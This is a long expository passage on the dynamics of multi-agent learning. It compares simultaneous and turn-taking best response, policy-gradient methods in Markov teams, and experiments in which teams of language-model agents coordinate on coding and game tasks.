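A heuristic argument estimates the number of equilibria. Take three agents with 50 actions each and a fully shared objective. A profile is an equilibrium if its value is higher than the values of the 147 profiles that differ from it in one agent's action. The probability of this is 1/148, or 1/(n(m − 1) + 1) for n agents with m actions each. With 125,000 profiles, that gives about 845 equilibria.

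*Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) gives the same formula for the number of peaks in a random fitness landscape, where the sites of a genetic sequence correspond to agents. The paper's formula for the variance implies a standard deviation of about 17, so nearly every game of this size has between 800 and 890 equilibria.

Suppose each simultaneous step takes the team to a profile unrelated to those it has visited. The team would then find an equilibrium after about 148 steps on average. If it never found one, it would return to an earlier profile and start a cycle after about 440 steps on average. The team would reach an equilibrium before it cycles about 88% of the time.

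The real chance of settling is probably higher, because the team can also settle from the roughly 1,250 profiles at which only one agent has a better action. That agent then moves alone, as in turn-taking, so W rises, and there is a 60% chance that no agent has a better action afterward. Including these profiles gives an average of about 65 steps and a 97% chance of settling, which fits the simulations. The estimated chance is above 99% for four agents, but about 89% for three agents with only 10 actions each. Cycles should therefore be more common in small games, which the simulations don't cover.

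The number of equilibria alone doesn't explain why two agents behave so differently. The simple version of this estimate would give two agents with 50 actions a 44% chance of settling, but the true figure is about 5%. The assumption of fresh profiles fails with two agents because each has just responded to the other's previous action, which gives the other about an even chance of going back to that action.

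Suppose three agents go from (a, b, c) to (a′, b′, c′). Agent 1 goes back to a only if a is its best response to b′ and c′. But agent 2 chose b′ in response to a and c, and agent 3 chose c′ in response to a and b, so we have no reason to expect (a, b′, c′) to have a high value. Agent 1 therefore has a 1 in 50 chance of going back. For a two-cycle to start at this step, all three agents must go back at once, which has a probability of 1 in 125,000.

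### The cost of settling this way

If simultaneous moves keep taking the team to profiles it has not visited before, its welfare before it settles is no better than under random play. With standard normal payoffs and a shared objective, expected welfare stays close to 0 for about 65 steps and then jumps to about 2.8. The best profile is worth about 4.4 on average.

Three agents who take turns in a fixed rotation also end at about 2.8, but reach it after only two or three turns. Over the first 100 steps, the simultaneous team averages about 1.3 and the turn-taking team about 2.7. Simultaneous moves therefore settle when there is a third agent, but they are still not a good way to search.

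The difference in computation is even larger. Each simultaneous step requires computing 148 payoffs, so 65 steps require about 9,600. Turn-taking requires about 220, including those computed in the turns that confirm the equilibrium.

Agents that take turns still converge quickly in larger teams. *Random Potential Games with Partial Interactions* (Gayral, 2019) reports that n agents in a fixed rotation need between n and about 1.78n turns on average to converge when n is large. If a randomly chosen agent moves at each step, the average is of order n log n.

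### Comparison with policy gradient

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also compared simultaneous best response with softmax policy gradient in three-agent games with λ of at least 0.85. In softmax policy gradient, each agent keeps a score for every action and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The agent then adjusts the scores in the direction that raises its expected payoff.

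With 50 actions per agent, best response reportedly converges in about a thousandth of the time the gradient method takes. With 100 actions, it is between a thousand and ten thousand times faster. The gradient method often takes several thousand steps, compared with fewer than 100 for best response at high λ. The gradient method usually ends with slightly higher payoffs, although best response does better on average at the lower correlations in the games with 100 actions.

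The number of steps is a poor measure of computation, however. As Gayral points out, finding a best response among m actions takes m − 1 comparisons. A gradient learner that estimates its direction from experience can use just one payoff per step, while a simultaneous best-response step uses 148. At one payoff per step, several thousand gradient steps would use no more than the roughly 9,600 payoffs that best response needs. But a gradient learner that calculates its direction exactly has to average over everything the other agents might do, which can involve all 125,000 payoffs. Best response then has an even larger advantage than the step count suggests.

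Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that best response earns more during learning, but they compare the gradient method's average payoff over its whole run with the payoff that best response reaches at the end. This leaves out the steps before best response settles. Over several thousand steps the omission makes little difference, since 65 steps with payoffs near zero lower the average by only 1% or 2%. But for a team that has only 50 steps, the comparison doesn't show which method earns more.

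### Is there a proof for three or more agents?

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues conjectured that teams of three or more agents also settle, but they had no proof, and the conjecture still appears to be open. They simulated at most four agents, and a game with four agents and 50 actions each has 6.25 million profiles. Larger teams should be feasible to simulate, because a program can generate each payoff only when an agent first looks it up, as Gayral's code does, instead of filling in the whole payoff table.

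The closest later theorem, in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, covers games where each agent's payoffs are independent of the others'. A game is connected if, from every profile that isn't an equilibrium, best responses by one agent at a time can lead to every equilibrium. Among games that have an equilibrium, the share that are connected approaches zero for two agents, 98.7% for three and 99.998% for four as the number of actions grows. In connected games, best response with inertia eventually reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

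This is a similar contrast between two agents and three, but it doesn't settle the conjecture. Inertia is enough for convergence in every common-interest game, whatever the number of agents. Common-interest games with many equilibria are also rarely connected. W rises along every best-response path, so no path can lead from a profile to an equilibrium with lower W.

A proof for simultaneous moves would probably have to show that the team keeps reaching nearly fresh profiles for long enough to find an equilibrium. The two-agent proof only has to control the influence of earlier choices for about 14 steps when the permitted failure probability is 5%. For three agents, the heuristic suggests the search takes about 1.3m steps, so a proof would have to account for more earlier choices as m grows.

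### Larger teams with overlapping moves

Durand and colleagues simulated random potential games with up to 250 agents. The agents revised their actions at random times and their moves often overlapped, but the teams still converged.

These simulations are stronger evidence than the paper's theorem on settling time. The theorem's proof compares the process with a simpler one in which every payoff an agent looks up is a new random draw. Gayral, who was supervised by two of the paper's authors, found critical gaps in this comparison that they had not managed to repair.

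If two agents revise at the same fixed interval and start close together, their moves overlap every time. In Gayral's simulations, adding random variation to the intervals solved this problem, and the average time to settle was then roughly proportional to the number of agents.

Overlaps do more harm when agents must try an action to learn its payoff, because another agent may change the result during the trial. Gayral models agents that test one alternative at a time and keep it if it seems better. With randomly timed trials, the average time to settle is at least of order (n(m − 1))², however often the agents act. Without overlaps, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n(m − 1), up to logarithmic factors.

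### Objectives with more structure

In the random-payoff model, similar profiles have unrelated values, which is unrealistic for most tasks. If three agents are writing a report and one rewrites its section, the other two sections stay the same, so the report's quality will usually change little. An improvement to one section will also tend to remain an improvement after another agent edits a different section.

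Games with more structure usually have fewer equilibria. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) studies this in fitness landscapes, using the correlation between a mutation's effects before and after another mutation. In its unstructured models, which have no special pattern of interactions, the expected number of local optima always falls as this correlation rises. The correlation is 0 when all values are independent and 1 when contributions simply add up, in which case there is a single optimum.

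Simultaneous moves aren't necessarily less likely to settle when a game has fewer equilibria. In the game with one shared resource and a private resource for each agent, every equilibrium is optimal, yet the whole team can cycle forever. Whether play settles therefore depends more on how one agent's choice affects the others' best responses than on the number of equilibria.

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model from physics can be treated as a random game. Each agent chooses +1 or −1, and every pair of agents has a random number J, which may be negative. A pair contributes J if its two choices match and −J if they differ. Welfare W is the sum of these contributions over all pairs, divided by the square root of the number of agents.

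Because W is a sum of terms that each involve two agents, simultaneous best response can end only in an equilibrium or a two-cycle. Erba, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, point out that welfare can fall under rules that update agents together, so these rules may end in a cycle.

By symmetry, expected welfare is exactly zero at every step if the starting profile doesn't depend on the J values. If we reverse the sign of every J and start from the same profile, every agent's choice at step 1 is reversed. At step 2, the J values and the other agents' choices are both reversed, which cancels out, so each agent's best response is the same as in the original game. This pattern repeats, so choices are the same at even steps and reversed at odd steps. Either way, the same agents match as in the original game, but every J has the opposite sign, so welfare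 does too. Since both versions of the game are equally likely, expected welfare is zero.

This holds for any number of agents. It doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns independent payoffs, but it shows that having many agents isn't enough to make simultaneous moves converge.

Moving one at a time works very well in the same model. Erba and colleagues simulated up to 40,000 agents and estimated the welfare per agent that very large teams would reach:

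| Which agent switches next | Welfare per agent |
|---|---|
| A random agent that would gain | 0.726 |
| The agent with the most to gain | 0.723 |
| The agent with the least to gain | 0.764 |
| Best possible profile | 0.763 |

Choosing the smallest improvement each time takes longer, but the estimated welfare it reaches is indistinguishable from the best possible. Random order reaches about 95% of the optimum. Erba and colleagues also tested a synchronous rule modelled on choosing the largest gain, in which only some agents switch at each step. They found evidence that it may also reach the best possible welfare per agent.

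## Experiments with reinforcement learners that share a reward

A reinforcement learner has no access to the payoff table. It tries actions and shifts towards those that have brought high rewards. In most tasks its actions also change the situation the team faces next, so an action with a low immediate reward may be the best choice because it leads to higher rewards later.

### Policies instead of actions

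The standard model is a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state and all agents act at once. Their actions and the state determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a set of policies is the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some discount factor γ below 1. A Markov team is a Markov game in which all agents receive the same reward.

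The earlier definitions carry over with policies in place of actions. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, an agent faces a single-agent learning problem, and its best response is an optimal policy for that problem. In a Markov potential game, when one agent changes its policy, that agent's value changes by exactly as much as a common potential does. In a Markov team, the shared value is the potential.

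In *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022) experiment with a small Markov team. Each agent is at position 0 or 1. At every step it aims for one of the two and gets there with probability 0.9. With two agents, the reward is 3 if both are at 0, 2 if both are at 1, and 0 otherwise. The average reward per step is 2.45 if both always aim for 0, 1.65 if both always aim for 1, and 0.45 if they aim for different positions. The first two policies are equilibria, and the second earns 67% of the optimum.

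The state can make it easier for agents to leave a poor joint policy. Suppose both agents aim for 1 when they are both at 1, and aim for 0 in every other state. If one agent instead aims for 0 when both are at 1, it lowers the next reward by 1.2 on average. But it also raises the probability of moving to a state where both agents aim for 0 from 19% to 91%. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, the later gain is worth about 2.3. One agent can therefore improve on this joint policy by changing only its own part, although a mismatch would never raise the reward if the game lasted a single step.

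Agents that best-respond one at a time still converge, because the team's value keeps rising and there are finitely many deterministic policies. But an agent with 5 actions and 20 states has about 95 trillion of these policies. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* lists potential games among those where best responses converge in polynomial time. This isn't true in general, because some Max-Cut games have exponentially long runs of best responses.

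When all agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing, which violates a basic assumption of single-agent theory, as Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel point out in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*.

### Updating one agent at a time

The simplest remedy is to update one agent's policy while the others stay fixed. In *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that convergence results for single-agent learning then extend to Markov potential games, and they bound how far the policies can fall short of the optimum. In their experiments, updating this way significantly improved cooperation for several policy-gradient variants, in both classic and more complex games.

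The 2022 paper, by three of the same researchers, has a similar theory but a different experimental result. It uses natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of how much better the action is than the policy's average. In each round, every agent separately takes K such steps against the others' current policies, and only the agent with the largest gain keeps its new policy.

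If K is at least 4/((1 − γ)²ε), each agent gets within ε/2 of its best response. As with agents that ignore small gains, the team then reaches an ε-equilibrium in at most 2R/ε rounds, where R is the range of the potential. Multiplying by K gives a total of order R/((1 − γ)²ε²) steps. For γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range up to 20, and an accuracy of ε = 1 requires K to be 1,600. In practice, much smaller values of K worked: K = 5 was best for teams of three and five, and K = 50, the largest tried, was best for teams of two.

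Chen, Zhang and Doan also bound the number of rounds with low welfare, for games where one agent's change has a limited effect on the others' values. In a Markov team, these rounds must come first because the value never falls. Suppose five agents start at 1% of the optimum and the values satisfy the inequality used earlier for diminishing returns. Because the theorem's proof tracks percentage growth, its bound allows up to 20 policies below one third of the optimum. But the inequality directly implies that the largest gain in each round is at least (OPT − 2V)/5, where V is the current value, so three rounds of exact best responses are enough to pass one third.

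Diminishing returns are harder to guarantee when rewards depend on the past. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) optimises one agent's policy at a time, holding earlier agents' policies fixed, as in the first round of turn-taking. If a reward depends on where agents have recently been, an additional agent's visits can reduce what the next visit adds. The standard proof doesn't cover this case, so the paper derives a modified guarantee.

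The experiments in the 2022 paper used teams of two, three and five agents, with ten random starting policies for each team size. Simultaneous natural gradient converged fastest and reached the highest welfare, followed by the one-at-a-time version and then ordinary simultaneous policy gradient.

The two papers' findings are compatible if the harm from simultaneous updating depends on the task and the step size. When steps are small, the agents' gains nearly add up, so simultaneous updating lets all five agents improve, while updating one agent at a time discards four of the five updates. The 2022 experiment used exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. Its game also rewards agents for being in the same position, so agents that change in the same way don't interfere with each other.

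If the two taxis start with the same policy and use simultaneous natural gradient, they settle at a 50% probability for each trip as long as the step size is below 4. With a step size of 10, both alternate between a 99% and a 1% probability of driving home, and their expected payoff stays at about 1.01. Two identical programs would stay in this cycle, but a small difference between their starting policies would grow and eventually break it.

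HAPPO, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2021, updates agents one at a time, in random order within each round, and each update takes into account the changes made by earlier agents. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves a guarantee for a related method. After K rounds, the bound on what an agent could gain by deviating is proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

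### Guarantees for agents that learn together

Agents that learn simultaneously can also converge if their steps are small enough. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents following their own policy gradients reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, within a number of iterations of order 1/ε⁶ when they estimate the gradients from experience. According to *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), later work improved this bound to 1/ε^4.5, compared with 1/ε² for exact gradients and 1/ε for natural gradient. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the last three bounds by about 30,000, 100 and 10.

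*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of a potential to teams whose members' rewards differ slightly. When one agent changes its policy, the change in its reward matches the change in a common function to within an error α, which depends on how much the rewards differ. An agent can therefore gain from a change that lowers the function, so small differences in reward can undermine the argument that one-at-a-time updates must converge.

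Fictitious play also extends to Markov teams, but the proof needs new ideas because an agent's total payoff isn't linear in its own policy. In *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022), each agent treats the current state as a one-shot game whose payoff combines the immediate reward with an estimate of what the team will earn from the next state on. The agents best-respond to one another's average past play and keep updating these estimates. Baudin and Laraki prove convergence to the set of equilibria whose policies depend only on the current state. They assume that play can reach any state from any other whatever the agents do, and their updating rule requires knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities.

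None of these results guarantees a good equilibrium. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that independent learners can reach an equilibrium with arbitrarily low welfare, and that the outcome depends heavily on where they start. In their solution, agents still update together but act in order within each step, so later agents can respond to earlier agents' actions.

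In the box-lifting game, agent 2 would see whether agent 1 was lifting. Once agent 2 had learned to lift whenever agent 1 did, lifting would be agent 1's best action. But agent 1 must lift often enough for agent 2 to learn this response. If every agent sees all earlier actions and keeps trying every action, any approximate equilibrium is also close to optimal. However, the bound on how far it falls short of the optimum contains a factor of 1/ν^(2n−1), where n is the number of agents and ν is the smallest probability any agent ever gives an action. With five agents and ν = 0.1, that factor is a billion.

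Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel also present an algorithm that guarantees team-optimal policies, not just an equilibrium, for agents that see the state but not one another's actions. As with log-linear learning, no algorithm with this guarantee can converge quickly in every team.

### Gradual updates and the choice of equilibrium

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, deal with the shifting environment by having agents learn in batches. During a batch, every agent keeps its policy fixed and estimates how good each action is given the others' policies. After the batch, each agent leaves its policy unchanged with probability λ. Otherwise, it moves the action values behind its policy a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates. If α is 1, it switches immediately to its estimated best response.

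At every step, each agent chooses its action at random with a fixed probability. The learning rule, Expected SARSA, accounts for this future exploration. The target is therefore an equilibrium among policies that keep exploring, which may differ from an ordinary equilibrium.

Martucci and colleagues prove that, with long enough batches, the agents reach such an equilibrium with any desired probability below one. The theorem assumes weak acyclicity, which holds for both Markov teams and one-shot common-interest games. The proof relies on periods when one agent happens to update in many successive batches while the others keep their policies fixed.

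Such luck can be extremely rare. If α = 0.1, an agent needs 44 updates to close 99% of the gap between its old and new values. With two agents and λ = ½, the probability that a given agent updates alone for 44 batches in a row is 1 in 3 × 10²⁶. The learners may settle much faster in other ways, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how long they take to settle.

Gradual updates also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Martucci and colleagues study this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents have separate rewards. They use exact action values and simulate each combination of settings 2,000 times. The cases of interest have two equilibria, one where both agents always defect and one where each cooperates if both cooperated in the previous round. When agents switch immediately, they reach the cooperative equilibrium 25% of the time. In one setting, very small steps raised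 this share to over 60%. With other payoffs, small steps can favour defection instead.

The outcome often depends on which agent switches strategy first. If one agent plays the cooperative strategy and the other always defects, each prefers to switch to the other's strategy, and the first to switch determines the equilibrium. With small steps, an agent tends to switch sooner if it has more to gain and its initial preference is weak.

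A new calculation suggests that this race helps teams with a shared reward. In a two-agent game that pays 10 if both choose left, 8 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise, one agent starts by choosing left and the other by choosing right. With immediate switching and inertia, both equilibria are equally likely. With very small steps, the agent choosing right has 10 to gain by switching, while the agent choosing left has 8. If the strength of each agent's initial preference is drawn uniformly between zero and the same maximum, the agent choosing right switches first 60% of the time, which brings the team to the equilibrium that pays 10.

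In general, let A and B be the payoffs at the better and worse equilibria, and let c be the payoff at the mismatch where the agents start. They reach the better equilibrium with probability

1 − (B − c) / (2(A − c)).

This always exceeds one half, because both agents start from the same payoff and the move to the better equilibrium gains more. In the box-lifting game, if one agent starts by lifting and the other by sweeping, they end up lifting together 99.5% of the time. But small steps don't help if both start by sweeping, because the team is then already at an equilibrium.

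### When all agents share one policy

Developers often train a single network and give every agent a copy, so all agents have the same policy and training searches only among symmetric profiles. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agents are interchangeable, any local optimum of this restricted search is a Nash equilibrium, even when agents may choose different policies.

The reason is simple in a one-shot game. Suppose one of n agents could gain g by switching to some action. If all n agents each shifted a small probability δ towards that action, the expected payoff would rise by about nδg, so the symmetric profile was not a local optimum.

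The result covers changes by one agent, but several agents may still gain by changing in different directions at once. When both taxis drive home with the same probability p, their expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. Neither taxi can then raise the payoff above 1.5 by acting alone, but the payoff rises if one increases its probability of driving home and the other decreases its own by the same amount. Emmons and colleagues identify broad classes of games where randomised symmetric optima are unstable in this way.

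Separate learners leave such an optimum if they start out even slightly different. Suppose the taxis start one percentage point apart and use ordinary gradient steps of size 0.01. The gap between their probabilities grows by 2% per update:

| Update | Probabilities of driving home | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% and 49.5% | 1.50 |
| 117 | 55% and 45% | 1.51 |
| 198 | 75% and 25% | 1.63 |
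| 233 | 100% and 0% | 2.00 |

The reward hardly changes for the first half of this run, so an observer could easily conclude that the taxis had finished learning. Two taxis that share one policy stay at a reward of 1.5. Giving each taxi an identification number as an input would let the shared network treat them differently and reach 2.

A symmetric optimum is stable if every agent strictly prefers a single action. If both agents choose left in the 10-or-8 game, any small change to their policies lowers the payoff, even if both change at once.

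### Coordination that collapses and recovers

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to reach a single goal on a square grid. The grids were 8 to 32 cells wide, and the number of agents ranged from about 3% to 50% of the cell count. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations, each with up to 1,500 training episodes and 50 random seeds. All agents used the same deep Q-learning network, which took each agent's identification number as an extra input.

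Each agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.005 per step. The agents have similar aims but don't share a reward. The main measure of coordination is the share of test episodes in which all agents reach the goal. Yamaguchi also tracked how far apart the agents arrived and how much the network's prediction errors varied, taking large variation as a sign that the agents were changing one another's environment.

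Coordination was stable on small grids with few agents and nearly disappeared on crowded ones. With 16 agents on a 16 × 16 grid, arrival times quickly moved closer together and joint success rose smoothly. With 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid, both measures repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Yamaguchi attributes these cycles to competition between the agents' tendency to synchronise and the shifts caused by their learning.

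The pattern resembles simultaneous best response, but its cause is uncertain. The agents share one network, so every update can change all their policies, and no agent computes a separate best response. Prediction errors can also vary because the goal is hard to find or the network is learning poorly.

When Yamaguchi removed the identification numbers, the stable and fragile kinds of coordination both disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the shifts in the environment. But the shared policy still changes during training without those numbers, so this test doesn't hold the environment fixed. The test's learning curves also cover only the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids, not the larger grid where the cycles appeared.

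The episode rules may explain part of the link between arriving together and succeeding. An episode ends once the total reward reaches 80% of the number of agents, which can happen before the last agents arrive. If test episodes end the same way, a fast team can fail the test because the episode ends before its slower members arrive.

A more direct test would be to pause training during a collapse, give each agent its own copy of the network, and then update only one agent's copy. If performance then improved steadily, simultaneous learning would be a likely cause of the cycles. If performance kept fluctuating, the cause would probably be that agent's own learning.

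### Measuring welfare during training

Chen, Zhang and Doan plot the team's value at each iteration as a share of the best possible value, which shows transient welfare directly. In their experiments, an ordinary policy gradient method with a neural network started ahead of simultaneous natural gradient but finished behind it. A team that must act after a short training period might therefore prefer a different method from one that can train for longer.

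Reward curves from test episodes may overstate what agents earn while learning, because exploration is often switched off during tests. For a robot team that learns while it works, the relevant rewards are those earned with exploration on. In Yamaguchi's experiment, the probability of a random action starts at 100% and takes about 228 episodes to fall to 1%. Even then, with 18 agents still moving, at least one takes a random action on about one step in six.

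Averaging over runs can hide cycles. In the earlier example, ten agents alternate between a welfare of 1.1 and 10. Suppose half the runs are at 1.1 whenever the other half are at 10. The average then stays at 5.55, although welfare is never 5.55 in any single run. Plotting individual runs would reveal the cycle, as would measuring how much welfare changes from one update to the next within each run.

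The choice of horizontal axis can also change which method looks faster. Suppose each policy update requires 1,000 episodes. Five agents that update one at a time need 5,000 episodes for a full round, while five that update together can use the same 1,000. A curve plotted against rounds does not show this difference. If the agents earn rewards during those episodes, updating one at a time also leaves old policies in use for five times as long.

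A smooth, flat curve doesn't establish that the team has reached an equilibrium, as the taxis' long plateau shows. Chen, Zhang and Doan therefore also plot the Nash gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. They can calculate it exactly in their small game, but estimating it in a large task requires training a new best response for each agent while the others stay fixed. If that training stops too early, the estimate will be too small. Even when the gap is zero, the team might still gain if several agents changed their policies together.

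## Experiments with teams of language models

A language model can be given the team's objective in its instructions, while a reinforcement learner has to learn it from rewards. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) reports the language-model experiment closest to simultaneous best response, in which coding agents repaired different modules of one program at the same time.

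### A two-cycle between coding agents

The agents shared one score, the number of failed checks. In each round they all started from the same version of the program, and each edited only its own module without seeing the others' edits. One program had to apply a coupon discount exactly once, and either the pricing module or the checkout module could apply it.

That program started with 21 failed checks. In round 1 the agents fixed most of the bugs, but two of them added the discount, so customers got it twice and 5 checks still failed. In round 2 both removed it, which again left 5 failures, and in round 3 both put it back. The program would have been fixed if only one of them, either one, had removed the discount, so the two agents faced the same coordination problem as in the two-taxi game.

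Li and colleagues compared several ways of organising the work on seven three-module programs, with 21 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7 on Claude Sonnet 5. In 11 of the 28 runs, two agents' first edits conflicted like this:

| Method | Solved, conflict in round 1 | Solved, no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Apply all edits | 0 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| Apply all edits only if the score improves | 1 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
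| Agents take turns | 11 of 11 | 15 of 17 |
| Test each edit alone, then combine | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| One agent repairs everything | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |

Rejecting joint edits that don't improve the score stops the cycle but rarely fixes the program. Making both removals leaves the score at 5, so the coordinator rejects them and the program still applies the discount twice.

Testing each edit alone works better. Suppose the modules fall into k groups such that no check depends on two modules in the same group. The gains from edits within a group then add up exactly, and the group with the largest total gain has at least 1/k of all the gains. If the coordinator knows which modules interact, it can apply only that group's edits, which lets several agents move at once without ever making the score worse.

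On these small programs, a single agent cost the least and usually finished in one call. Parallel work helped on larger programs with explicit rules for what each module should do. With 32 modules, excluding verification time, parallel agents took 4.1 minutes and a single agent took 15.3, but the parallel agents' input cost was about twice as high. The parallel agents had no conflicts, presumably because each agent's best edit hardly depended on the others'.

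### Do the agents pick the best answer?

The coding agents made edits that would have helped on their own, but these weren't necessarily the best edits available. In small games, the best response is easy to calculate, so researchers can check whether agents choose it. The next three studies use small games, but the players' payoffs are only partly aligned, so none of these is a common-interest game.

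In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource, or act as firms whose combined output lowers the price. The agents chose simultaneously in each round. When prompted to maximise their payoff for the current round only, they best-responded, and play converged to the Nash equilibrium apart from small random deviations. When the prompt didn't specify how many rounds to plan for, the agents seemed to mix short-term and long-term play at random, and play became unstable.

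One theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) covers agents that predict one another's next actions and best-respond to those predictions. If the predictions become accurate, play eventually reaches an equilibrium of the one-round game. The dynamics in the earlier sections are a cruder version, in which every agent predicts that the others will repeat their last action.

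Kang tested two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs per game and at least 200 rounds per run. In rounds 190 to 200, agents that predicted before acting always played actions consistent with some equilibrium. Agents that chose directly, with their reasoning switched off, did so in four games but never in the fifth, where a seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. The game closest to a common-interest game is the "battle of the sexes", in which both agents want to match but prefer different matches, and every run of it ended in a match. These results cover only late play, so they don't measure how long the agents took to settle or what they earned before that.

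Other models switch back and forth when a best responder would not. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in ten-round games. In one game, called Harmony, action A gives an agent a higher payoff than B whatever its partner does, and both agents get their highest payoff when both choose A. A best responder would therefore play A in every round. But without messages, both agents switched action after every round in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents and 498 of 600 pairs of Granite 3.3 8B agents. In most of these pairs, the agents chose A together and then B together.

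The agents aren't best-responding here, although their play looks like a two-cycle. A game like Harmony is therefore an easy way to screen a model before attributing its oscillations to simultaneous moves. The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, switched much less often, so frequent switching isn't common to all small models.

### Do they look further ahead?

Best-responding agents ignore how their current action will affect what others do later, but language models sometimes take this into account. In a two-firm game that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents began at the equilibrium output of 5, which earned them 25 each. One then cut its output to 4, although this lowered its profit to 24. The other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75 and earned about 28. In the bidding game, the researchers' cooperative prompt explained why restraint would benefit everyone and suggested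 how to signal it, so the agents didn't have to discover the idea themselves.

The same willingness to accept a temporary loss could get a team out of a poor equilibrium. In the box-lifting game, suppose two agents are both sweeping and one lifts alone for a round. A best-responding partner then lifts too, and the score rises from 2 to 100.

Kang's second experiment suggests that prompting alone may not produce such foresight. All agents received a prompt describing a cooperative strategy and telling them to expect the partner to follow it. Agents that inferred the partner's strategy and simulated future rounds followed the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time in rounds 190 to 200. Agents that predicted only the next action and agents that chose directly never did.

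Yao and colleagues also found that agents care about fairness. They model an agent's motives as its own payoff, plus some weight on the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from the others. In a common-interest game, caring about the others' payoffs doesn't change an agent's choice, because everyone's payoff is W. The penalty could still do harm by pulling agents towards the same action when they should divide the work.

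### What the agents can see

In theory, an agent needs to know only enough about the others' actions to calculate its best response. For the firms, that is the total output. But Yao and colleagues found that groups of agents cooperated when they saw each other's individual actions and behaved erratically when they saw only the total. The same state can also be presented as prose or a table, or as a few statistics or a full distribution. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) treats the choice of description as an experimental variable and argues that it can affect both individual responses and the whole population's behavior.

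*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a guessing game in which the agents see even less. Ten agents each pick a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages, and they don't know how many other agents there are.

The danger is overcorrection. If the total is 5 too low and all ten agents add 5, it ends up 45 too high. Real agents don't know the size of the error, but they can still all move too far in the same direction. These are the success rates for four models, all now old, with roughly 100 groups for each combination of model and prompt:

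| Model | Plain instructions | Each agent has a persona | Persona, plus "think about the others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most groups of the smallest model kept overshooting, first one way and then the other. In separate tests of GPT-4.1 with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the odds by about 50%. That fits the theory, because randomness makes identical agents less likely to all make the same move at once.

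### Agreeing is easier than dividing up work

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents a set of common goals. Agents exchanged messages with their neighbours for several rounds, all writing at the same time, and then each gave one final answer. A run counted as a success only if the whole network met the goal.

In the consensus task, all agents had to name the same value, while in the colouring task, neighbours had to choose different groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, and GPT-4.1 mini each solved 99% of the consensus tasks, but Gemini solved 62% of the colouring tasks and GPT-4.1 mini only 5%. Electing a single leader also requires agents to give different answers, yet Gemini succeeded 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 86%. The agents had unique names, so a simple rule such as picking the first name alphabetically could have helped.

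This colouring task would be easy for best-responding agents who take turns, because the number of colours is one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) points out that agents can then resolve every conflict locally, whereas with only three colours they may have to coordinate across the whole network. On its turn, an agent can always pick a colour that none of its neighbours has, and neighbours who move later will avoid that colour. A network of 16 agents therefore needs at most 16 turns, one for each agent.

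The language models had only four to six rounds of messages for this task, and they spent some of those rounds working out a plan. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents sometimes agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. The agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as networks grew, and its success rate was close to zero with 100 agents.

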